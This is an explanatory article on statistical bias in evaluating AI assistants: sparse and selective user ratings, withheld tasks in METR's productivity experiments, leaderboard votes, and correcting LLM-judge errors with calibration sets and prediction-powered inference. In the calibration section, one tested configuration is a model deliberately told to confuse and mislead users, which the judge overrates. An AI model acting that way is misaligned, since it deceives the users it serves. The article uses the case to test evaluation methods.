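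According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), researchers have found that testing credit models on approved applicants misrepresents both their accuracy and their fairness for all applicants. In medicine, selective testing can overstate the disease rate rather than understate it, because if doctors mostly test patients who seem ill, disease is more common among the tested than among everyone else.

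Selective labels can also look like concept shift, as Ulichney and Coston point out. If the officers become stricter, defaults among approved applicants with irregular incomes will fall, although the applicants haven't changed.

### User ratings in practice

Users rarely rate an assistant's responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%.

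Typed feedback comes more often from unhappy users than from happy ones. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the developers' follow-up messages and found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. A developer has to explain what went wrong to get a better answer, but doesn't need to comment on a good one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied users often end the conversation.

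Thumbs can have the opposite balance. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, includes 563,612 interactions that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025, of which 79.8% got a thumbs-up. This doesn't mean that satisfied users were more likely to rate. The relationship is

odds of a positive rating = odds of satisfaction × (response rate of satisfied users / response rate of dissatisfied users)

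A thumbs-up share of 79.8% means about 3.95 thumbs-up for every thumbs-down. If 95% of all interactions satisfied the user (19 to 1), dissatisfied users were 4.8 times as likely to leave a rating as satisfied ones. If only 60% did (1.5 to 1), satisfied users were 2.6 times as likely to leave one. The monthly thumbs-up share rose from 75.7% to 83.6% over the period, which could mean that Claude improved or that different people started rating it.

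Ratings also depend on when a product asks for them. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), a study of an assistant for cooking and home repairs, users who never started a task gave an average rating of 3.05 out of 5, while those who finished one gave 4.17. Asking only at the end of a task would therefore over-represent satisfied users.

The best evidence on how asking for feedback affects it comes from video game reviews. In October 2019 the game store Steam began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. Chen, Zheng and Zhu compared reviews written just before and just after the three-hour mark in *Ask More, Hear Less* (2026), using 21.6 million reviews of 315 games. After Steam's change, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just above the mark as just below it, and the gap in the share of positive reviews between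 the two sides grew by 6.6 percentage points. A game is the same at two hours and fifty minutes as at three hours and ten, so the prompt probably caused most of these differences.

The prompted reviews were also less sensitive to changes in a game. The share of a month's movement in reviews from the first two hours of play that carried over to reviews just above the threshold fell from 73% before the prompt to 18% after it. For reviews just below the threshold, the share fell only from 81% to 64%. A team that starts prompting its users should expect a higher score that falls less when the product gets worse.

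Hired annotators can't simply supply the missing ratings, because they may judge differently from users. In the study of the task assistant, three annotators rated 100 conversations, 20 from each level of the users' five-point scale. The users' average was therefore 3.0, but the annotators' was 2.7. Even a rating from every user would measure satisfaction, which is not always the same as quality. *Who's in Charge?* found that users approved of conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions at a higher rate than average.

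### Why the counts cannot separate quality from willingness to rate

Let q be the share of conversations that satisfy the user, r₊ the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating, and r₋ the chance that a dissatisfied user does. Assuming that ratings are honest, on average

positive ratings / N = q × r₊

negative ratings / N = (1 − q) × r₋

These two equations have three unknowns, so the bank's satisfaction rates given earlier, 75% and 37.5%, are only two of many possible rates. All of the following fit the bank's 150 positive and 250 negative ratings from 10,000 conversations.

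| Satisfied (q) | Satisfied customers who rate (r₊) | Dissatisfied customers who rate (r₋) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| 37.5% | 4% | 4% |
| 75% | 2% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.7% | 25% |

Any satisfaction rate from 1.5% to 97.5% is possible. A longer log would not narrow this range. Sorting the conversations by topic wouldn't help either, because each topic adds two equations and three unknowns.

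### Correcting ratings with outside knowledge

The missing information has to come from something other than the ratings. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) try to supply it with rough knowledge of how often users rate. Their method first groups interactions into topics by embedding similarity. The simplest version assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to rate. It weights each topic's share of positive ratings by the topic's share of all interactions (post-stratification) and pulls the estimates for topics with few ratings towards the overall average. This corrects for some topics attracting more ratings than others, but not for dissatisfied users rating more readily than satisfied ones within a topic.

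A fuller version gives each topic its own q, r₊ and r₋. It also adds two priors, which are assumptions about likely values that the data can adjust. The first centres the response rate of satisfied users on 7%, and the second centres the ratio r₋/r₊ on 2.5. Both are fairly loose, since one standard deviation is a factor of 1.6 for the first and 1.8 for the second.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested the method on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored several models' responses to each prompt. They counted scores of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, which gave a true satisfaction rate of 62.5%, and then simulated users who rated some of the responses. For each topic, they drew the satisfied users' response rate from between 2% and 12% and multiplied it by a random factor to get the dissatisfied users' rate. The table gives the error in percentage points for different limits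 on that factor.

| Highest possible ratio r₋/r₊ | Plain average of ratings | Weighted by each topic's response rate | Fuller model, weak priors | Fuller model, informed priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 24.1 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 33.0 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 35.9 | 12.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, the plain average is off by 25 to 43 points across these settings, but in the detailed results its error is only 2.5 points when satisfied and dissatisfied users rate equally often. In that case the informed priors make the estimate worse, because they assume a difference in rating rates that doesn't exist. In the other three settings they reduce the error to between 4 and 13 points. At the main setting, a limit of 10, the four Bayesian models without informed priors are off by 22 to 33 points.

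The test favours the method in two ways. The prior is centred on 7%, exactly the average response rate in the simulation, which a real team would not know. The true rate is also close to the middle of the scale, so always guessing 50%, without using the ratings, would be off by 12.5 points, about as much as the informed model at its worst. The model's 95% intervals contained the true rate in all 50 repetitions of the main setting, but they were typically 40 points wide. That width fairly reflects the uncertainty, though a bank could hardly use such an interval to decide whether its assistant was good enough.

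For a new product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the priors from the feedback dashboard by provisionally assuming that half of the interactions are satisfactory. At the bank, r₊ would be twice the rate of positive ratings per conversation, or 3%, and r₋/r₊ would be 250/150, or 1.67. Putting these values back into the two equations gives q = 1.5%/3% = 50%. The result would be 50% whatever the ratings were, because the values were calculated by assuming 50%. Morandi and Viswanathan deny that this is circular because the priors are wide enough to allow for other values of q, but the counts give almost no reason to prefer those values.

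How well a model fits the observed ratings doesn't show how accurately it estimates the true rate. The simplest model and the informed one predicted the observed counts about equally well, but the simplest missed the true rate by 26 points and the informed one by eight. The clustering left 49% of the interactions without a topic, and the test excluded them. A team that did the same with its own log would estimate satisfaction for only about half of its traffic.

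The paper motivates the method with a real product whose ratings showed 34% satisfaction, which the correction raised to a "recovered" 83%. For a single topic, dissatisfied users would have to leave ratings at about 9.5 times the rate of satisfied users to produce that gap. Both percentages come from an earlier disclosure, Gupta and Morandi (2025), *BIAS-CORRECTED MULTI-AGENT USER FEEDBACK ANALYSIS SYSTEM FOR LLM PERFORMANCE OPTIMIZATION*, which describes the same method and shares an author with the later paper, so they are not independent evidence that the correction works. Morandi and Viswanathan leave testing on a labelled production system to future work. A random audit of unrated conversations would supply the missing equation directly.

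### Tasks withheld from a randomized experiment

Participants can also choose which cases enter a randomized experiment and which of those they finish. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, encountered both kinds of selection when it tried to measure how much AI tools speed up software developers. In its first study, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

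The second study began in August 2025 and covers 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. The ten developers who returned from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

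Randomization makes the two groups of tasks comparable, but only among the tasks developers submit. In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of developers said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Some developers declined to take part for similar reasons, and METR thinks that cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour made this worse. The tasks and people that would have shown the largest speedups were the most likely to be missing, so METR believes its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true benefit.

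Unfinished tasks probably push the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the group without AI, and one finished none of them. Suppose each group has ten tasks, nine of which take two hours with or without AI. The tenth takes three hours with AI and 12 without. The average is 2.1 hours with AI and 3.0 without, so AI saves 30%. If the developer gives up on the 12-hour task and the researchers drop it, the average without AI falls to 2.0 hours and AI appears to slow people down by 5%. A log of every task's assignment, finished or not, would reveal the difference in completion rates but not the withheld tasks, because developers never entered them.

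The size of the bias is unclear. METR says that the selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the public data and found a speedup of 6% overall, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD also made an assumption that was deliberately generous to AI, that half of the cases were missing and resembled the most favourable ones in the data, and got a speedup of about 20%. The 30% to 50% in METR's survey is the share of developers who withheld at least one task, so the share of tasks missing could be much smaller. But the withheld tasks could have larger speedups than any in the data.

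METR has considered six other approaches:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, would improve compliance.
- Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but would represent their normal work less well.
- Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would reduce the selection of tasks. It would worsen the selection of developers and make effects harder to detect.
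- Observational data, such as code repositories and transcripts, would avoid forbidding AI to anyone, but people would still choose when to use it.
- Questionnaires would be cheap, but METR's earlier work found developers' estimates of their own speedup unreliable.
- Tests of AI agents working alone would avoid the need for developers, but would measure the effect on their productivity only indirectly.

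### Votes on model leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks models by volunteers' votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and chooses the better one, a tie, or "both are bad". Hiding the names prevents visitors from voting on reputation, but it doesn't affect who visits, what they ask, or whether they vote.

The mix of voters can decide which model wins. Suppose 60% of programmers prefer model A to model B, but only 45% of other voters do. A wins with 57% of the vote if programmers cast 80% of the votes, but loses with 48% if they cast 20%. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) found that preferences differed substantially between groups of votes, both on this leaderboard and on one called HUMAINE.

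HUMAINE's creators recruited and paid voters instead of waiting for volunteers. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes how they had 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compare 28 models, and sampled them by age, ethnicity, location and political affiliation. Researchers can therefore weight the votes to match a population on those characteristics. But paid participants may not ask what they would ask in ordinary use, and programmers might still be over- or under-represented within every group.

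Close rankings are especially sensitive to which votes are collected. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which models rank at the top. The researchers searched for the most influential votes to remove, so removing the same number at random would usually matter far less. However, some voters may have a stake in the result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) cites studies in which users worked out which model had written an answer and voted for their favourite. It argues that Arena may make this easier by telling companies when testing of their models begins.

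Voters' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines about 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of unchanged models. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that appeared often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

A change in who votes can't fully explain this, because the share also rose by 1.90 points a month among voters the researchers could track over time. They identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people. They also controlled for the prompts' language and difficulty, but the data didn't include the prompts' text, so the prompts may have become harder in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

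The rankings were much more stable. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Chen and colleagues also reduced the average trend in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19 by subtracting the change in votes on other unchanged models. A company whose ratings are falling could similarly keep an old version of its assistant in a blind comparison. If the old version's ratings fall just as fast, users have probably become harder to please.

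### Human times from successful attempts only

METR's best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon, also depends on selected cases. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically has about four engineers attempt each task, then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed and ignores the rest.

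Suppose two engineers finish a task in 2 and 8 hours, and two others give up. The geometric mean of the successful times is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. If the other two would each have needed 16 hours, the geometric mean of all four times would be 8 hours. A model with a 50% success rate on tasks like this would therefore get a time horizon of 4 hours instead of 8 if only the successful times were counted.

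*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, acknowledges that using only successes makes tasks look shorter and so understates what models can do. The effect is largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. METR's payment scheme made this worse by encouraging engineers to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Because of this incentive, the time at which someone gave up is a poor guide to how long the task would have taken. A log of attempts should therefore record why each attempt stopped as well as when.

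The average time also depends on the type of mean. In the example, two and eight hours have a geometric mean of four hours and an ordinary mean of five. The geometric mean reduces the influence of very long attempts, and METR (2026) estimates that using the ordinary mean would make its average times about 25% longer. METR prefers the geometric mean because it predicts models' success better, so this is a choice of estimand and not necessarily a bias.

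METR had no valid human completion time for 29% of the 228 tasks, in some cases because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. Human times are missing most often for the longest tasks, which matter most for the strongest models. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

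## Automated graders that err systematically

A team can avoid most missing labels by having a program, often a language model, grade every response, but the grader's mistakes can bias a score as badly as missing labels do. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers that Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, gave to multiple-choice law questions. The grader passed 72.3% of the answers, but only 33.4% were correct.

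Mistral Large had Gemma's reasoning but not Gemma's final choice or the correct one, which makes grading hard. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) also reports high error rates when grading models get no reference answer and must solve each problem themselves.

Reference answers help only if they are right. If 4% of the bank's reference answers are based on its old refund rules, a grader that follows them gives a perfect assistant 96%. It also gives full marks on the questions with outdated answers to an assistant that still applies the old rules.

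### Correcting the pass rate

A grader's sensitivity is the share of true successes it passes, and its specificity is the share of true failures it fails. The bank's grading program passed all 7,500 successes and 500 of the 2,500 failures, so its sensitivity was 1 and its specificity was 0.8. Suppose a stricter version still passes those 500 failures but fails a tenth of the successes, which lowers its sensitivity to 0.9. It passes 6,750 + 500 = 7,250 of the 10,000 conversations, so the observed success rate is 72.5%, while the true rate is 75%.

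In general,

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

This grader's two kinds of error cancel only if the true rate is two-thirds. It measures a true rate of 40% as 48%, and a true rate of 90% as 83%. It also shrinks every difference between assistants to 70% of its real size.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

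For the bank, this is (0.725 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.525/0.7 = 75%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model graders. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes failures at the same rate as successes. When it is 0, the grades contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

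### How many human labels the correction needs

A team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a group of cases with both a human label and a grade. Let θ be the true rate, p the observed rate among n graded cases, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. With m₁ successes and m₀ failures in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀] / J²

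Suppose the bank's experts label 200 randomly chosen conversations and find 150 successes and 50 failures. The corrected rate has a standard error of 3.4 points. Averaging the 200 expert labels alone gives a standard error of 3.1 points, so with this formula the 10,000 automatic grades make the estimate slightly less precise.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the formula beats using human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even with unlimited graded cases. They tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, as judges of Chatbot Arena votes, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, so whether the formula helps depends on the task as well as the grader.

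The correction removes bias. In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and 200 calibration cases, the uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the errors cancelled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every true rate. Lee and colleagues then used GPT-4.1-mini to estimate the Arena win rates of six older models, with a tenth of the human votes used for calibration. Over 100 random splits of the data, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate similar models.

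Correction can improve a ranking or make it worse. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never put all six models in the same order as human voters did, while the corrected rates did so in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw rates gave the right order in 86% of splits and the corrected rates in only 46%, because the noise from the small calibration set outweighed the reduction in bias. With 40% of the votes used for calibration, the corrected rates gave the right order in 75% of splits and the raw rates in 61%.

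### Calibration sets with a different success rate

Teams often collect calibration cases to study a grader's mistakes, so the cases include a much higher share of failures than the log does. Suppose the bank's calibration set has 100 successes and 100 failures, and the grader passes 90 of the successes and 20 of the failures.

A pass is more likely to be a true success in the log than in this set, because successes are more common in the log. In the log, 93.1% of passes are true successes, compared with 81.8% (90 of 110) in this set. Of the set's 90 fails, ten (11.1%) are really successes. Applying the set's shares to the log gives an estimated success rate of 0.725 × 81.8% + 0.275 × 11.1% = 62.4%, which is almost 13 points too low.

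The table follows Lee and colleagues in comparing four ways of using human labels. Each assumes that a different quantity is the same in the calibration set and the log.

| Method | What must be the same | Estimate if calibration cases are a random sample | Estimate if half are successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the human labels | The share of successes | 75% | 50% |
| Add the average of (human label − grade) to the observed rate | The average gap between label and grade | 75% | 67.5% |
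| Use the share of passes and of fails that are truly successes | The chance of success, given the grade | 75% | 62.4% |
| Use sensitivity and specificity | The chance of a pass, given the true outcome | 75% | 75% |

The second method is the basis of prediction-powered inference. The fourth, which uses the grader's sensitivity and specificity, is the only one that stays unbiased when the calibration set's failure rate differs from the true rate. This is because a grader that reads one response at a time should judge a failure the same way however common failures are. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that held the true rate at 50% and varied the calibration set's rate from 25% to 75%.

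However, the third method is better if the calibration cases are a random sample of the log. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that it has the lowest possible variance in large samples. With the bank's 200 random labels, the third method's standard error is 2.3 points, compared with 3.4 for the sensitivity and specificity formula and 3.1 for human labels alone. A team that can draw its own calibration sample should draw it at random and use the third method. The fourth method is for teams that have inherited a calibration set whose mix of cases doesn't match the log.

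The difference is greatest when the grader is weak. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 to judge Arena comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with about 40 to 50 human votes for calibration each time. The 90% intervals based on sensitivity and specificity were 76 to 96 points wide, so they ruled out almost nothing. The best methods gave intervals of 27 to 30 points, but averaging the same human votes without a judge would give about 23 to 26 points, so judges this weak did not help.

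### Error rates that change

The sensitivity and specificity formula fails when the grader's error rates differ between the calibration set and the log. The bank's grader passes a quarter of the failed answers about disputes but none of the failed answers about accounts. In the log, 2,000 of the 2,500 failures are disputes, so the grader's specificity is 0.8. In the bank's old test set, only half of the failures are disputes, so its specificity is 0.875. If the bank calibrates on the old test set, the formula estimates the log's success rate as (0.725 + 0.875 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.875 − 1) = 77.4%.

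Correcting each topic separately solves this. The grader passes 81% of account questions and 64% of disputes, and the formula corrects these rates to 90% and 60%, or 75% overall. Lee and colleagues suggest also correcting short and long responses separately. However, each group needs its own calibration cases, and the method corrects only for differences the team has recorded.

A grader's error rates may also differ between models. Suppose the bank's new assistant succeeds as often as the old one but writes tersely, and the grader recognizes only 80% of its successes. Its observed rate is 65%. Correcting this with the old assistant's error rates gives (0.65 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7 = 64.3%, so the new assistant appears to be 10.7 points worse than the old one. The raw scores differ by only 7.5 points, but dividing by J enlarges differences caused by grader error as well as real ones.

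Fiedler found an extreme case in biology questions. As the grader, Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of the correct answers by the open model Qwen 2.5 7B but only 74.6% of those by Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points.

| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
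| Qwen's sensitivity and specificity for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate sensitivity and specificity for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction ranks the wrong model higher with high confidence. Using separate error rates for each model avoids that mistake, but J for Gemma was only 0.09, which makes the interval too wide to be useful. The last method identifies the better model but overstates its lead, and its interval excludes the true value.

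Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether the two values differ. This check would have caught the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the values did not differ significantly. In mathematics, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind (interval 3.0 to 15.6), although the two models were within 0.3 points of each other. Sharing error rates is therefore risky when two models are close.

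All these methods also treat the human labels as correct. If the labels contain errors, the estimated sensitivity and specificity measure agreement with the labeller, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out. Suppose the bank has a perfect grader, which reports 75%, and calibrates it against the careless labeller who flips one label in ten. The grader appears to have a sensitivity of 0.964 and a specificity of 0.75, so the formula changes its correct score to 70%, the wrong rate the labeller would report.

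A team can correct this error if it knows how often the labeller errs and if, among cases with the same true outcome, the labeller's and grader's mistakes are independent. The second condition fails if a customer's polite sign-off leads both to misjudge the outcome.

### Calibrating scores instead of passes

Many graders give a score, such as 0 to 100, and turning it into a pass or fail discards information. Causal Judge Evaluation, the method that Landesberg and Narayan propose, keeps the score and learns from a small set of trusted labels what each score is worth. It works as follows:

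1. A cheap judge scores every response from a base configuration (a model with its prompt and settings), and a trusted source labels a small random share of them.
2. The software fits a curve that converts scores into expected labels and never falls as the score rises. If responses scored 60, 70 and 80 have average labels of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, with equal numbers of each, the curve gives both 70 and 80 the value 0.65.
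3. Other configurations answer the same prompts. The judge scores their responses, and the curve converts the scores.
4. The trusted source labels a small sample from each new configuration to test whether the curve still holds.

The curve can also adjust for response length, because language-model judges often favor long answers regardless of quality. The confidence intervals come from refitting the curve on many resampled versions of the data, because a curve based on few labels is uncertain. With 1,000 prompts and trusted labels for 5% of them, this uncertainty made up about 90% of the total variance.

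Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on the Arena prompts from their reweighting experiment. The five configurations were Llama 3.3 70B, an identical copy, the same model with a different prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version told to confuse and mislead users. GPT-4.1-nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted labels.

Calibration improved the scores much more than the ranking. It raised the share of pairs in the right order only from 90.9% to 94%, but it cut the typical error from 8.3 points to 2.6 on a 100-point scale. The raw scores' 95% intervals never contained the true value, while the calibrated ones did about 95% of the time (leaving out the misleading configuration). With about 5,000 prompts and trusted labels for 5% of one configuration's responses, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly for about $4, compared with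 $55 for labelling everything with GPT-5.

However, the trusted labels came from GPT-5, which received the same grading instructions as the smaller judge. The experiment shows that a small model's scores can predict a larger model's scores, but not how well either predicts what people think. A preference that both models share, such as one for confident answers, would not appear as an error.

Landesberg and Narayan also compared their method with the sensitivity and specificity formula on 9,999 pairs of Arena answers. Their method's typical error was 0.4 points, against 6.1 for the formula, and its margin of error was 1.5 points, against 13.6. But the formula was less biased when they changed the share of successes in the calibration set. The true rate was about 51%, and their method's estimate was 14 points too low when 30% of the calibration set were successes and 14 points too high when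 70% were. The formula's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. Their method assumes that a given score means the same in both sets, so it has the same weakness as the third method in the bank's table.

### Testing whether a calibration still holds

A curve fitted to one configuration may not suit another, even on identical prompts, because the new responses may have a style that the judge overrates. Landesberg and Narayan therefore recommend labelling about 50 to 200 responses from each new configuration and computing the average of

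trusted label − value predicted by the curve

If this average differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the calibration does not carry over. They call this a transport test, and it can also be run for a new time period or group of users. The copy, the new prompt and the larger model all passed. The misleading configuration failed with an average of −0.31, so the curve overrated it by 31 points out of 100. When a test fails, they advise refitting the curve with labels from that configuration or not reporting an absolute score for it.

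Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the bank labels 100 conversations and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error is four points, and the test would miss a true bias of five points about three times in four. The average difference can also be zero when the curve overrates long answers and underrates short ones by the same amount. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge this and suggest testing subgroups separately.

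The second experiment used short programming problems, with unit tests as the trusted labels and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The base configuration, GPT-4o, passed the unit tests 87.4% of the time. Two other GPT-4o configurations passed the transport test, but this is weak evidence because their success rates, 87.2% and 87.4%, were almost the same as the base's. GPT-4o-mini's own code succeeded 80.9% of the time, and it failed the transport test with an average of −0.065.

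The judge could barely tell working code from broken code (J was about 0.05), which seems a simpler explanation for that failure than the one Landesberg and Narayan give, that a model was judging its own work. The curve therefore gave every configuration roughly the base rate, and its prediction was right only for configurations that performed like the base. It predicted 87.4% (80.9% + 6.5%) for GPT-4o-mini, exactly the base configuration's rate, and 84% for deliberately buggy code, which succeeded 56% of the time.

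If the labelled responses are a random sample from the new configuration, they can also correct the estimate, as in two-phase sampling. Adding the average difference between their labels and the curve's predictions lowers GPT-4o-mini's estimated score from 87.4% to 80.9%.

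## Correcting for shifted inputs and missing labels together

An evaluation can have the wrong mix of inputs and also lack labels for many of its cases. Correcting only one of these faults can leave much of the error in place.

Suppose the bank's test set again has 800 account questions and 200 disputes, but the experts labelled only half of the account questions and a quarter of the disputes, because disputes take longer to check. They chose which conversations to label at random within each topic. They found 360 successes among the 400 labelled account questions and 30 among the 50 labelled disputes, a raw success rate of 86.7%. The true rate in deployment is still 75%. The bank also has grades from its original grading program for all 10,000 logged conversations.

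### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) averages automatic predictions over many cases and uses a smaller set of human labels to correct their average error. For a mean, the formula is

average prediction over the unlabelled cases + average of (label − prediction) over the labelled cases

Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, point out that survey statisticians already had this formula for estimating means, under the name "difference estimator". The formula is nearly the same as the two-phase formula when every case has an equal chance of getting an expert label.

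PPI works well when the labelled cases are a random sample of the target. With 200 random expert labels, it corrects the bank program's figure from 80% to 75%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 3.1 for the labels alone.

As in two-phase sampling, inaccurate predictions add noise but not bias. If only a small share of the cases have labels, PPI beats the labels alone when

variance of the predictions < 2 × covariance of labels and predictions

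A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the predictions by a number between 0 and 1, chosen to minimize the variance, so that useless predictions get little weight. The team has to estimate that number too, which is hard with few labels. Song and colleagues cite a result that, for normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation between labels and predictions exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. This threshold is about 0.10 with 100 labels and 0.24 with 20.

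PPI fails when the labelled cases don't represent the target. The bank's program makes no mistakes on account questions but wrongly passes a tenth of all disputes. Disputes are half of deployment, so the program overstates the success rate there by five points. Only 50 of the 450 labelled test questions are disputes, and about five of those are false successes, so it overstates the rate on the labelled questions by only 1.1 points. PPI therefore estimates 80% − 1.1% = 78.9%, give or take about 1.2 points, a range that excludes the true rate of 75%.

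The original PPI paper covers covariate shift, but only when the team knows the density ratio. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) notes that existing PPI methods have no general, theoretically justified way to handle such a shift, and uses missing-data theory to derive versions that do.

### Adding weights to the correction

A doubly robust estimator keeps PPI's structure but weights the errors so that they represent the target. Let m(x) be the outcome predicted for input x, N_T the number of target cases and N_S the number of source cases, labelled or not. The estimate is

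(1/N_T) × sum over target cases of m(x) + (1/N_S) × sum over labelled source cases of a(x) × [Y − m(x)]

The first term is the average predicted outcome in the target, which requires no target labels. The second estimates how far off that average is, using source cases where the true outcome Y is available. The weight is

a(x) = [q(x)/p(x)] / π(x)

where q(x)/p(x) is the importance weight, as before, and π(x) is the chance that a source case of kind x has a label.

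| Topic | Labelled cases | Importance weight | Chance of a label | Combined weight | Average error (label − grade) | Weighted sum of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account questions | 400 | 0.625 | 50% | 1.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Disputes | 50 | 2.5 | 25% | 10 | −0.10 | −50 |

Dividing −50 by the 1,000 test questions gives a correction of −5 points, which lowers the program's 80% to 75%. If the bank knows the weights, the standard error is about 2.3 points. Post-stratifying the 450 labels without using the program also gives 75%, but with a standard error of 3.5 points.

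The bank can calculate the weights without knowing why labelled disputes are scarce. Each topic makes up half of deployment, but labelled account questions make up 40% of the test set and labelled disputes 5%, so the weights are 0.5/0.40 = 1.25 for account questions and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for disputes. The weights would be the same if the test writers had included only 400 account questions and 50 disputes among the 1,000 and the experts had labelled all of them.

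### Why one correct model is enough

Let μ(x) be the true expected outcome for input x and α(x) the correct weight. Labelled cases of kind x make up p(x)π(x) of the source, which equals q(x)/α(x). On average, the estimate is therefore

sum of q(x) × m(x) + sum of [q(x)/α(x)] × a(x) × [μ(x) − m(x)]

Subtracting the true mean, the sum of q(x) × μ(x), leaves

bias = sum of q(x) × [m(x) − μ(x)] × [1 − a(x)/α(x)]

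For every x, the first bracket is zero if the outcome model is correct, and the second is zero if the weights are correct. The bias is zero if either is correct, which is what "doubly robust" means. The table shows the bank's estimate for each combination of correct and incorrect outcome model and weights.

| Predictions | Correct weights (1.25 and 10) | Equal weights (2.22 for every label) |
|---|---|---|
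| True success rates, 90% and 60% | 75% | 75% |
| The program's pass rates, 90% and 70% | 75% | 78.9% |

The bottom-right figure is the PPI estimate, which uses biased predictions and gives every labelled case the same weight.

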